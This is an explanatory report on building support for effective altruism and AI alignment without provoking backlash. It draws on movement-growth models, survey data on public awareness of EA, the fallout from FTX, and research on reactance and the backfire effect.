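# Building support for AI alignment and effective altruism without provoking backlash

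## Effective altruism, AI alignment and the meanings of backlash

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Effective altruists helped turn alignment into a research field, and politicians and journalists now often speak of the two as a single cause. Advocates of both want more support from researchers, donors, officials or voters. They have disagreed for years about how fast to seek it, because outreach that goes wrong can leave a cause weaker than if there had been no outreach.

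### What the terms mean

The idea behind effective altruism goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. An October 2026 explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the idea from Singer to two organisations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had left jobs in finance, began comparing charities by their results at GiveWell in 2007. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income.

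*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, compares the cost of saving a life in poor and rich countries. Insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. The same money can save about 180 times as many lives in the poorest countries. By similar reasoning, adherents look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. The last criterion makes the movement harder to popularise, because problems that everyone else neglects tend to sound odd, such as the suffering of farmed animals or the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

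In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. They sort technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures. AI safety in the wider sense also includes politics, such as laws and company commitments meant to prevent serious harm.

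Not all specialists accept this vocabulary. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects classing alignment as part of safety, because a system can meet its designers' intentions and still hurt people. A chatbot that helps a criminal, for example, is aligned with its user but dangerous to everyone else. This is a fair point for engineers, but advocates mostly use "safety" more loosely to mean the whole effort and "alignment" to mean one part of it.

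The idea of existential risk drew effective altruists to AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) graded dangers by how many people they threaten, how severe they are and how likely they are. He called a danger existential only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A badly programmed superintelligence would qualify, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, since humanity could recover. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

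He also concluded that nobody can learn to manage such a risk by trial and error, so the precautions have to come before the first disaster. Advocates must therefore persuade people who have never seen the kind of disaster they are warning about.

### How the two causes became linked

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study these risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, and Ord became a research fellow there. A neighbouring online community, the rationalists, had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. The rationalists and effective altruists shared many members, as The Standard notes, and both liked to argue in probabilities. Some effective altruists also took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.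 On that view, extinction is worse than the deaths it involves because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

The movement then developed financial and personal ties to the AI field. GiveWell helped set up the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which became a leading funder of work on existential risk. Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and married Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who championed EA, invested early in Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed both in AI's promise and in its capacity for great harm. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

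Effective altruism and AI alignment overlap only partly. Alignment is a technical problem, and a researcher can work on it without any view about charity. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says it is false that EA is AI safety, and points out that global health and development has received much more of the money for years. Members are also divided. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 35% of the roughly 1,850 respondents analysed called AI risks a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than the rest did, so a newcomer and an insider may give different but honest descriptions of the movement.

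The two groups also differ in make-up. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists from outside technical alignment, surveyed by AE Studio, a company that works on alignment. Men outnumbered women roughly nine to one among the researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the researchers were under 30, and most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, while only six people across both samples called themselves conservative. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two web forums, so the percentages are rough.

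AE Studio concluded that effective altruists consider AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. In comments on the *Key takeaways* post, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which regularly surveys the movement, challenged this finding with larger samples in which people doing EA work ranked AI risk and biosecurity first. AE Studio had asked how promising each cause was, so respondents could rate every cause highly, whereas Rethink Priorities had asked which causes should get resources first. AE Studio agreed that the question about resources was the better guide to action, and the larger survey deserves more trust on this point.

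### Fields, movements and four strategies

Field building means recruiting and training specialists to work on a problem. One example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research institute that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Movement building means gathering and organising supporters to press for a cause, whether or not they have any special skill, through marches or membership drives, for example. Some activities serve both purposes. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* made the case for alignment to both future researchers and ordinary readers. The distinction matters because a movement needs far more people than a field to make a difference. *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand alignment researchers, so a few hundred able recruits would change the field noticeably, but a few hundred extra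 voters would change very little.

Advocates choose among four strategies, and many organisations mix them.

Those who recruit specialists look for people with rare skills and offer them courses, grants and jobs. They rely on these recruits to make discoveries or have influence inside AI companies. This approach can work without the general public hearing about it.

Others try to persuade legislators, civil servants and regulators through briefings, testimony and draft bills. Since few people make the decisions, access and expertise matter more than the number of supporters.

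A mass movement depends on having many supporters. Its organisers sign up members, hold demonstrations and get constituents to write to their representatives, expecting politicians to act once enough voters care.

Single-issue coalitions join groups that share one demand and perhaps nothing else. Residents who dislike a data centre's noise and power use can vote with people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, without either group having to adopt the other's views. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in the November 2026 elections.

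All four concern whom to address and how. Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe some who want developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and others who would rather make sure that the most responsible developers stay ahead.

### What counts as backlash

In 2026, American journalists often used "AI backlash" to mean public anger at the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) uses the word for voters' opposition to data centres. Backlash against advocacy, by contrast, is a reaction to advocacy that leaves the cause worse off than it would otherwise have been. Voters who are part of an AI backlash in Chow's sense could also help the cause of AI safety.

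Political scientists often study a narrower kind of backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, describe opinion backlash as what happens when individuals recoil from a salient event. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) adds that the change in opinion must be sharply negative and lasting, which rules out a dip in the polls that fades within weeks. Besides public support, a cause can lose donors, recruits or a bill that was close to passing.

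Whether a campaign caused backlash depends on what support would have been without it, not on what it was before. Suppose that 60% of voters favour an AI safety law, advocates run a campaign, and support falls to 55%. If the industry's advertising would have pushed support down to 50% anyway, the campaign raised support by five points. Now suppose support rises from 60% to 62%, but news of an accident would have lifted it to 66% without the campaign. In that case, the campaign lowered support by four points. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the campaign, so they have to estimate it, for instance by showing a message to a randomly chosen half of a sample or by comparing similar places.

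Criticism alone cannot show whether there has been a backlash. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's elite of embracing EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The article may have turned some readers against the movement. It may also have reached mostly people who already disliked EA, or introduced it to others who then looked into it. Robinson regards the scrutiny of 2026 as an opportunity because people have become curious. Determining which effects the article had would take evidence about what readers did next.

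Two other things are easily mistaken for backlash. The first is what political scientists call thermostatic opinion, in which the public often moves against whatever policy is advancing. A cause may lose a little popularity this way and still keep the law it won. The second is a prediction of backlash by opponents, who have reasons to make one even when they don't expect it to come true. Good Authority's *Good to know what is public backlash* describes opponents of school desegregation in the 1950s who claimed, often disingenuously, that moving too fast would deepen white resentment.

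### Five ways outreach can do harm

The simplest harm a message can do is to put off the people who hear it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, told AFP that he had at first found the movement's concern with AI "a little bit off-putting". He later changed his mind, but others who react the same way may leave and never hear the argument again.

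Outreach can also spread a distorted version of an idea, and an enthusiast who repeats it does the same damage as an enemy. Effective altruists argue that animal suffering counts morally, but a White House memo misrepresented their outlook as a preference for "shrimp over families". The memo was hostile, but Robinson concedes that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misread them in good faith.

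When a cause promotes a prominent supporter, its reputation comes to depend partly on that person's conduct. Bankman-Fried was once the face of effective altruism. The collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and his later conviction for fraud badly damaged the movement, even though most of its members had nothing to do with the fraud.

Success, or the prospect of it, can provoke organised opposition. In August 2025 the AI industry's backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It had $100 million to deter legislators who might slow AI's spread, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report on the midterms. It is uncertain how far safety advocates provoked these donors, who had fortunes at stake whatever the advocates said.

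Finally, a warning can hasten the danger it describes. Elon Musk warned for years that AI threatened humanity, and in 2015 he helped create OpenAI to guard against that threat. OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT and became a leading AI developer. In this case listeners understood the message, did not dislike it, and acted on their belief that AI would be powerful, so a rise in public concern is not by itself a measure of success.

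### A short chronology

- 2009: Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can.
- 2012: The same two philosophers found the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Musk and others create OpenAI.
- 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues found Anthropic.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
- 2024: A US court sentences Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.
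- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.
- August 2025: Leading the Future begins work.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quits Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies are gambling with people's lives.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development.
- Mid-September 2026: Trump administration officials denounce effective altruism by name.
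- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections, though Hiscott and Hendrycks call AI's influence on the congressional results unclear.

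## How reach, first impressions and accuracy affect growth

A campaign can make a cause better known without making it better liked. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) models movements in terms of awareness and inclination, and the Centre for Effective Altruism later used the model to plan its outreach. Awareness is how much a person knows about a movement and its ideas. Inclination is how favourably they feel towards those ideas, or would feel after learning more, so even someone who has never heard of effective altruism has a favourable or unfavourable inclination towards it.

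### The awareness/inclination model

The model plots each person as a point on a chart, with awareness of the movement on the horizontal axis and inclination toward it on the vertical axis. While a movement is young, nearly everyone is near the left edge, at different heights. People move right as they learn about the movement, and they may drift up or down a little. Those who end up at the top right know the movement, like it and do its work, while those at the bottom right know it and oppose it.

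Growth then leads to more growth, because supporters tell other people about the movement. Newcomers tend to become more favourable if they hear mostly from supporters, and less favourable if they hear from opponents. Cotton-Barratt adds that a small, enthusiastic group with no opposition may change public policy more easily than a larger group with vocal opponents.

He describes four ways growth can level off. In saturation, enough people have joined to do all the useful work, as when a fundraising drive meets its target. In collapse, people turn against the movement or lose interest in it (his example is Marxism). In controversy, nearly everyone knows the movement but only some support it, as with abortion. In acceptance, nearly everyone knows it and agrees, as with ending the use of lead in consumer products. He thought effective altruism was most likely heading for controversy, where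 he expected most large movements to end up.

Cotton-Barratt then compares two kinds of outreach. Publicity raises awareness, for example through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people but improves their inclination, for example through a persuasive opinion article. Which one works better depends on how the movement's growth will end. Suppose that the movement will reach a certain size whatever anyone does. Outreach can then only bring that size forward in time, and the gain is

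benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

Suppose a movement has 10,000 people, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Recruiting 10 extra people brings its growth curve forward by a day. This adds one day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 250 years of one person's work. Each extra recruit is therefore worth about 25 years of work. That figure would be only 2.5 years if the movement stopped at 20,000 people, and 2,500 years if it reached 10 million. Under these conditions, publicity is usually the better choice because it recruits faster.

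The calculation changes if outreach can alter the movement's eventual size. For example, the same movement might be on course for one million members. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people, a month's growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The stunt looks worthwhile at the current size, when 1% is only 100 people, but at full size the loss is 10,000. Growing a month ahead of schedule gains roughly 80,000 years of work, because 990,000 future members each start a month sooner. Once growth has levelled off, having 10,000 fewer members loses 10,000 years of work every year, so the loss overtakes the gain after about eight years. Cotton-Barratt calculates that over twenty years the stunt loses more than twice as much work as it gains.

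Small changes in feeling can matter this much because a demanding movement recruits from a small fraction of the population. Cotton-Barratt imagines that inclination to join follows a bell curve across about a billion people, and that only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join (a standard deviation measures how widely people vary). The movement would then have 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000, almost half as many again. He assumed the bell curve rather than measuring it, and the result depends on the shape of its upper end.

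Publicity is still the better choice if nearly everyone would join once they knew enough, or if inclination is very hard to change. The case for it is also stronger if work done soon is much more valuable than work done later, but then Cotton-Barratt would also move effort from recruitment of any kind to direct work on the problem. An advocate who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has less reason to build a movement than one who expects it in decades.

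He rated growth above direct work for young movements that might still become much larger, and the reverse for mature ones. He guessed that in 2015 a new effective altruist was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and that a noticeable improvement in one informed person's opinion of the movement was worth about $150,000. On these figures, advocacy is better than publicity only if improving one person's opinion costs less than half as much as gaining one recruit. He wrote that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but that he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

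His advice also differed by cause. Charities had already proved that they could reduce global poverty, so he thought most people might do more good by recruiting others than by adding to that work. For existential risk, he believed that a shortage of credible work was holding back interest, so researchers who could show real progress would attract more support than people who advertised the problem.

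All these calculations rest on the assumption that existing members drive growth. If outside events drive it, such as a new technology or a political crisis, adding one member today has much less effect on the movement's later size. This may well apply to AI safety, because each new AI product draws attention to the subject without help from advocates.

In a November 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt stood by his arguments but said he had overlooked the drawbacks of size. Members of a large movement spend more effort on communicating and coordinating, and extra work on the same problem achieves less and less, so doubling a movement might produce much less than twice the value. Because people also differ in how much they can contribute, he now thought a community might do best to include as many people as possible who are very well placed to help, and few others. That could mean a small community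 for some problems and a large one for others. He also withdrew the suggestion, implicit in his choice of examples, that global poverty was the most important idea to publicise. He had missed the drawbacks of size partly because work on poverty benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

### Two campaigns compared

Publicity can increase the number of supporters now but lower the eventual total. Suppose advocates can reach one million people, each of whom judges the cause once and never reconsiders. Campaign A is loud and crude, while Campaign B explains the cause better but reaches fewer people. Advocates choose one campaign, and everyone it misses hears B's version later.

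| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| People reached at first | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Share who join | 2% | 5% |
| Members at first | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| People who later hear B's version | 800,000 | 950,000 |
| Later members, at 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 |
| Total | 44,000 | 50,000 |

Campaign A leads Campaign B by 1,500 members at first but ends 6,000 behind. Only 4,000 of A's 200,000 listeners joined, but 10,000 would have joined if they had heard B's version.

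This result depends on the assumption that people never reconsider. Campaign A leaves 196,000 people who heard it and declined. If advocates later won over 6,000 of them, or about 3.1%, A would catch up. Among people who hear B's version with no earlier impression, 5% join, so A would fall behind only if a bad first impression cut a person's later chance of joining by more than about 39%. This comparison also assumes that people who declined B never join later, which is reasonable, since they have already heard the better version.

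The example also leaves out two things that could matter. People who disliked campaign A might complain about it to others, in which case A would finish with fewer than 44,000 members. On the other hand, the cause might need its supporters early. If a legislature votes on an AI safety bill before the later outreach begins, campaign A's 4,000 members are more useful than campaign B's 2,500.

### How ideas change as they spread

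Some people who decline a cause have only heard a poor description of it. Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, examines how such descriptions arise. Vaughan uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately people pass on an idea. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and the last player announces something quite different. They would garble the message less if they wrote it down, and not at all if they forwarded it by email. People who hear about effective altruism usually receive the words but lose the reasons and qualifications that go with them.

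Vaughan judges a channel of communication by four components:

- breadth, or how many ideas it allows people to explore;
- depth, or how much nuance they can add;
- environment, or whether the setting makes it easy for listeners to change their minds;
- feedback, or whether speakers can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate.

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well on them because the speaker can hear what the other person has misunderstood and correct it immediately. He also favours conferences that last several days.

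His main example of distortion is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument is complicated and depends on, among other things, whether somebody else would have done the job anyway and whether the person could do more good with their skills elsewhere. MacAskill defended it in a 15-page philosophy paper. He and other early promoters also gave a simpler version to newspapers, which ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The articles probably reached far more people than the paper. Effective altruists then heard their movement described as a scheme for earning as much as possible and giving it to charities that GiveWell recommends.

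It is unclear how many people still see the movement this way. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results from June 2023, includes a guess that earning to give and links with the technology industry put more people off than FTX did, but it does not measure this.

As a result, the Centre shifted its outreach from newspapers and broadcasters, once a priority, to books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic research. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* adds that inclination seems harder to change than awareness, so staff concentrate on informing people who are already sympathetic. This is a sensible way to find recruits, but it doesn't help an advocate who needs votes from people who aren't.

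Vaughan also feared what he called dilution. Effective altruists reserve the phrase "high impact" for problems they judge to be large, tractable and neglected. If people use the phrase loosely as it spreads, it could come to describe any problem for which someone has a plausible plan. People could then call themselves effective altruists while giving and working much as they did before. He was not sure how seriously to take this danger.

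### The case for looser and larger outreach

A campaigner who has advised politicians on social media and trained more than 500 activists accepts most of Vaughan's model but objects to using it as a reason to stay off social media. People will discuss effective altruism there whether or not its organisations take part. Someone who knows the idea only through a stranger's summary pictures an "almost you", which may be too flattering, too hostile or simply wrong. The campaigner therefore wants official accounts that state the movement's position in plain language. This is a good objection, because if the organisations don't post, people will often read a worse account from somebody else. However, the campaigner relies mainly on professional experience and has no figures on whether official accounts improve anyone's opinion of the movement.

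Other advocates point out that some ideas can be reported inaccurately without doing much harm. The founder of a new organisation that promotes effective giving argued that slightly inaccurate press coverage is often better than none. Vaughan agreed, admitting that he had not considered how much harm each misunderstanding does. He thought it was safe to spread the idea of giving to effective charities widely because it resembles what people already believe about charity. When he asked for counterexamples, a reader could think of only one, which came from a personal conversation rather than the media and probably affected a single person's donations. Judged by the harm a misunderstanding could do, warnings about powerful AI need more care, because they can encourage people to build it.

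*Making Effective Altruism Enormous*, a 2022 essay, takes the argument much further. It estimates that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced effective altruism at the time, and argues that the movement was at least a thousand times too small. Funding everything that does more good than giving cash to poor people would take at least tens of billions of dollars a year. The movement could not find enough new billionaires to supply that, but hundreds of millions of people with ordinary jobs could, by giving perhaps a tenth of their income. Americans already donate about half a trillion dollars a year, so choosing charities even slightly better would do a great deal of good. The essay therefore argues for welcoming people who give 1% of their income, or who care most about poverty in their own country.

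A reader replied that this plan suits causes that need money better than causes that need rare skills. Even with donations, a few people give most of the money. The reader also feared that discussions would lose nuance if the movement became much broader, and proposed that Giving What We Can address the general public while effective altruism stayed narrower. The author answered that the movement would lose less from a slight drop in nuance than it already loses by insulting possible allies. Cotton-Barratt's foreword supports the reader's proposal. Donors to the same charity don't have to coordinate, so having many of them causes few problems, whereas a research community becomes harder to run as it grows.

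People inside the movement have disagreed just as widely. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, published anonymous interviews on the question with people whose work it respects. One interviewee said that every philanthropist should know what effective altruism is. Another wanted to recruit only from roughly the most altruistic tenth of people and the top 1% of performers in each field. A third thought the answer depended on when advanced AI would arrive. If it was close, the movement's leaders would have no time for mass outreach, which would also mislead the public because it would probably not mention that those leaders expected the world to change completely within ten years. If AI was further off, the movement would need to teach younger people what it knew or it would eventually die out. This interviewee said uncertainty about the date had left the movement ambivalent about both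 plans.

### How many people know of effective altruism

Very few Americans have heard of effective altruism, though many say they have. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey from April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, in which 6,130 American adults picked the terms they recognised from a long list. Those who picked effective altruism had to explain what they thought it meant, and the researchers graded their explanations by two standards. The permissive one accepted a vague answer if the person had probably heard of the movement, and the stringent one required details that a person could hardly have guessed.

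Some people who met even the stringent standard had probably looked the term up. Of those who met it, 10.4% also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure term that only 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to have heard of.

Polls without such checks can mislead badly. In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities disputed this in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), using its own survey from that October. Over 12% of respondents said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *Pulse 2024* and *Wave 2 of Pulse* (2025) report larger surveys that Rethink Priorities has run since.

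| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of EA | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

These figures rule out a large rise in awareness of effective altruism, but their decline doesn't prove that awareness fell, because the researchers tightened their checks after 2022. Neither the FTX scandal nor the publicity for MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* made the movement familiar to the American public. Awareness of OpenAI, by contrast, rose seven percentage points to 62% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys.

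On Cotton-Barratt's chart, then, nearly all Americans were still at the left edge in 2025. Elsey and Moss also tried to find out how high up they were. In *Wave 2 of Pulse*, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a few sentences about it, which gave the example of comparing how much good charities do per dollar and named AI as one of the movement's concerns. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. People who already knew of the movement were more divided. Depending on the standard used to count someone as aware, 65% to 70% felt positive and 20% to 28% felt negative.

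We can't conclude that people like effective altruism less as they learn more about it. Those who already know of it are richer, younger, more educated and more often male than the rest of the population, and the others had read only a short, friendly description. Those who know of it are also few, at most about a hundred in a survey of about 5,600 people. Approving of a paragraph in a survey also takes much less commitment than joining a group or giving away a tenth of one's income.

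The surveys are more useful for deciding whom to tell about the movement. Women, Black Americans and Hispanic Americans liked the description more than the average person but were less likely to have heard of the movement. Cotton-Barratt's model would place many of them at the top left of the chart, where publicity does the most good and the least harm. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats (50% positive against 67%), and their opinion had fallen more than that of most groups since 2024. People gave all these answers well before Trump administration officials attacked the movement in September 2026, so opinion may now be less favourable.

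### What the FTX collapse changed

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud gave many journalists a reason to write about effective altruism, but most of the public did not connect the two. Rethink Priorities interviewed American university students between November 2022 and February 2023. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Among the general public, about 99% of those aware of the movement did not mention FTX.

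Among people who met the stringent standard in 2025, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower (4.4 on average) than those who had not (5.6). *Pulse 2024* reports that nine people in the 2024 survey alluded to FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine felt negative about effective altruism, and they made up over half of the people who did. This does not prove that hearing about FTX would turn an admirer into a critic. Elsey noted that some of these people may have encountered effective altruism only through the scandal. For them, FTX would have been a very bad first impression rather than a reason to change their minds.

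The collapse hurt the movement most among its own members. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied afterwards and 4% were more satisfied. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with it. Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction small, but some readers disagreed. They argued that members who rate a community three out of ten tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so one point is a large part of the range that researchers see. People's behaviour over the next year supports their view.

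The movement's organisations' own figures show a clear break in November 2022. The main newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month, then lost about 150 a month over the following months. New pledges to give through Giving What We Can fell by about 70% between 2022 and 2023. The number of people donating through EA Funds, which distributes money to projects in the movement, had grown year on year in every month since 2017. It started to fall in December 2022, and by September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year before. But 80,000 Hours saw no great change in its figures.

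Damage to the movement's reputation probably explains only part of this decline. FTX's founders had been among the movement's largest expected donors, and their foundation closed, so organisations had less money for outreach. Some of the comparisons also start in 2022, when publicity for MacAskill's book had drawn unusual attention to the movement.

These results are compatible with the scandal's small effect on the public. Many people who heard about the scandal had no opinion of effective altruism, and most of them still had none afterwards. The damage was among people who already knew the movement well enough to subscribe, donate or consider a pledge. Cotton-Barratt had argued that the opinions of strong supporters and strong opponents matter most, because these people are the most likely to talk to others about the movement.

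### Recovery and dilution

Effective altruism began to grow again in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (2026) reports that participation in its programmes rose by 20–25% at each level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, rose from 2,294 to 2,943, and the Centre says it did not lower its admission standards. Its pilot programme for university groups grew from 36 highly engaged members to 84, an increase of 133%, which the Centre mistakenly lists as 233%.

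Advertising seems to have helped in some places. EA Netherlands invested heavily in marketing its introductory course, and the number of people who completed it rose from 36 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. A Dutch organiser said the group put more effort into reaching new people because Rethink Priorities' surveys had found low awareness. This is a partial return to publicity, eight years after Vaughan recommended caution, but the advertisements lead to a course that explains the ideas at length. A newcomer who clicks on a crude advertisement might therefore still end up with an accurate understanding.

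Some members think that the movement is now growing in the wrong way. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026), hbesceli argued that effective altruism had become more ideological and less interested in the truth, in large part because of efforts to make it grow. This is a version of Vaughan's fear about dilution, but hbesceli worries about the effect of leaders treating growth as the goal, rather than about outsiders learning the ideas badly.

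The Centre's figures cannot settle this dispute, because a person can attend conferences and be satisfied with them while misunderstanding the movement's ideas. To settle it, someone would have to test what newcomers understand each year and compare the results with how fast the movement grew. A reader of *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* guessed, from impression alone, that the community could grow by about 30% a year without losing its nuance. Growth of 20–25% is within that limit.

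### Whether first impressions last

The movement's recovery shows that a scandal need not damage it permanently, but is much weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds. The people who joined in 2025 may never have heard of FTX, and those who turned away in 2022 may still dislike effective altruism.

That first impressions last is so far an assumption. Rethink Priorities surveys a different sample of the public each time, so its researchers can track average opinion but cannot tell whether any one person has reconsidered. The 951 members who compared their feelings before and after FTX's collapse had formed their first impressions long before it. Cotton-Barratt assumed for his estimate that an improvement in opinion would last twenty years after a movement stopped growing, and he listed how fast opinions fade among the questions that still needed evidence. Vaughan relied on newspaper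 headlines and on remarks that effective altruists had heard, and did not follow the people who read the headlines. Some people do reconsider, as Nadav Brandes did about the movement's concern with AI.

An experiment could measure how common this is. Researchers would give a crude account of a cause to one randomly chosen group and a careful account to another. Some months later, they would offer the careful account to everyone who had declined and count how many joined. With the numbers from the two-campaign example, crude publicity does lasting harm if fewer than about 3.1% of the people who turned it down join at the second attempt.

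## Why people resist persuasion

A listener who rejects a message may feel they are being told what to do, think of arguments against it, avoid a frightening thought, or dislike the person delivering it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these reactions, mostly with messages about health, the environment and party politics. The main question for advocates is how often this resistance leaves listeners further from the advocates' view than silence would have.

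### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people push back when someone threatens their freedom to choose, a reaction known as reactance. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) describes it as a motivation to restore the lost freedom. A smoker who reads "you must quit" may ignore the advice or light a cigarette to prove that the choice is still theirs.

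*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Most of these studies compared commands, such as "must" or "have to", with suggestions, such as "could" or "consider". Forceful words made readers feel that someone was restricting their choices. They became angry and thought of objections, and those who reacted most strongly were less likely to agree or to plan to change their behaviour. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, notes that the link between the strength of this reaction and being less persuaded was fairly weak. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so removing one "must" from a forceful leaflet may not help much.

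*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combines 33 studies, reports a correlation of 0.21 between forceful wording and anger, and of −0.23 between anger and persuasion (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). If wording affected persuasion only through anger, its effect would be the product of the two, about −0.05, which is tiny. The same calculation for negative thoughts gives −0.03. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers randomly assigned the wording but not the anger, and people who already disagreed with a message were probably more likely to be annoyed by it.

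Some audiences feel pressured more readily than others. In two experiments with pro-environmental images, *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) found that conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version of the message. Changing the images, such as replacing an angry face with a happy one, affected both groups about equally. Advocates can therefore reduce reactance with gentler words and pictures, but some people will still object to being asked at all.

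### The backfire effect

The backfire effect occurs when a message shifts people's beliefs away from the position it argues for. The best-known evidence for it comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In a 2005 experiment, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students' version also described an official report that had found Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

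Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who meet an unwelcome fact think up arguments against it, and may end up with more reasons for their old belief. Distrust of the press alone would not explain the result, because someone who distrusts a newspaper can ignore it.

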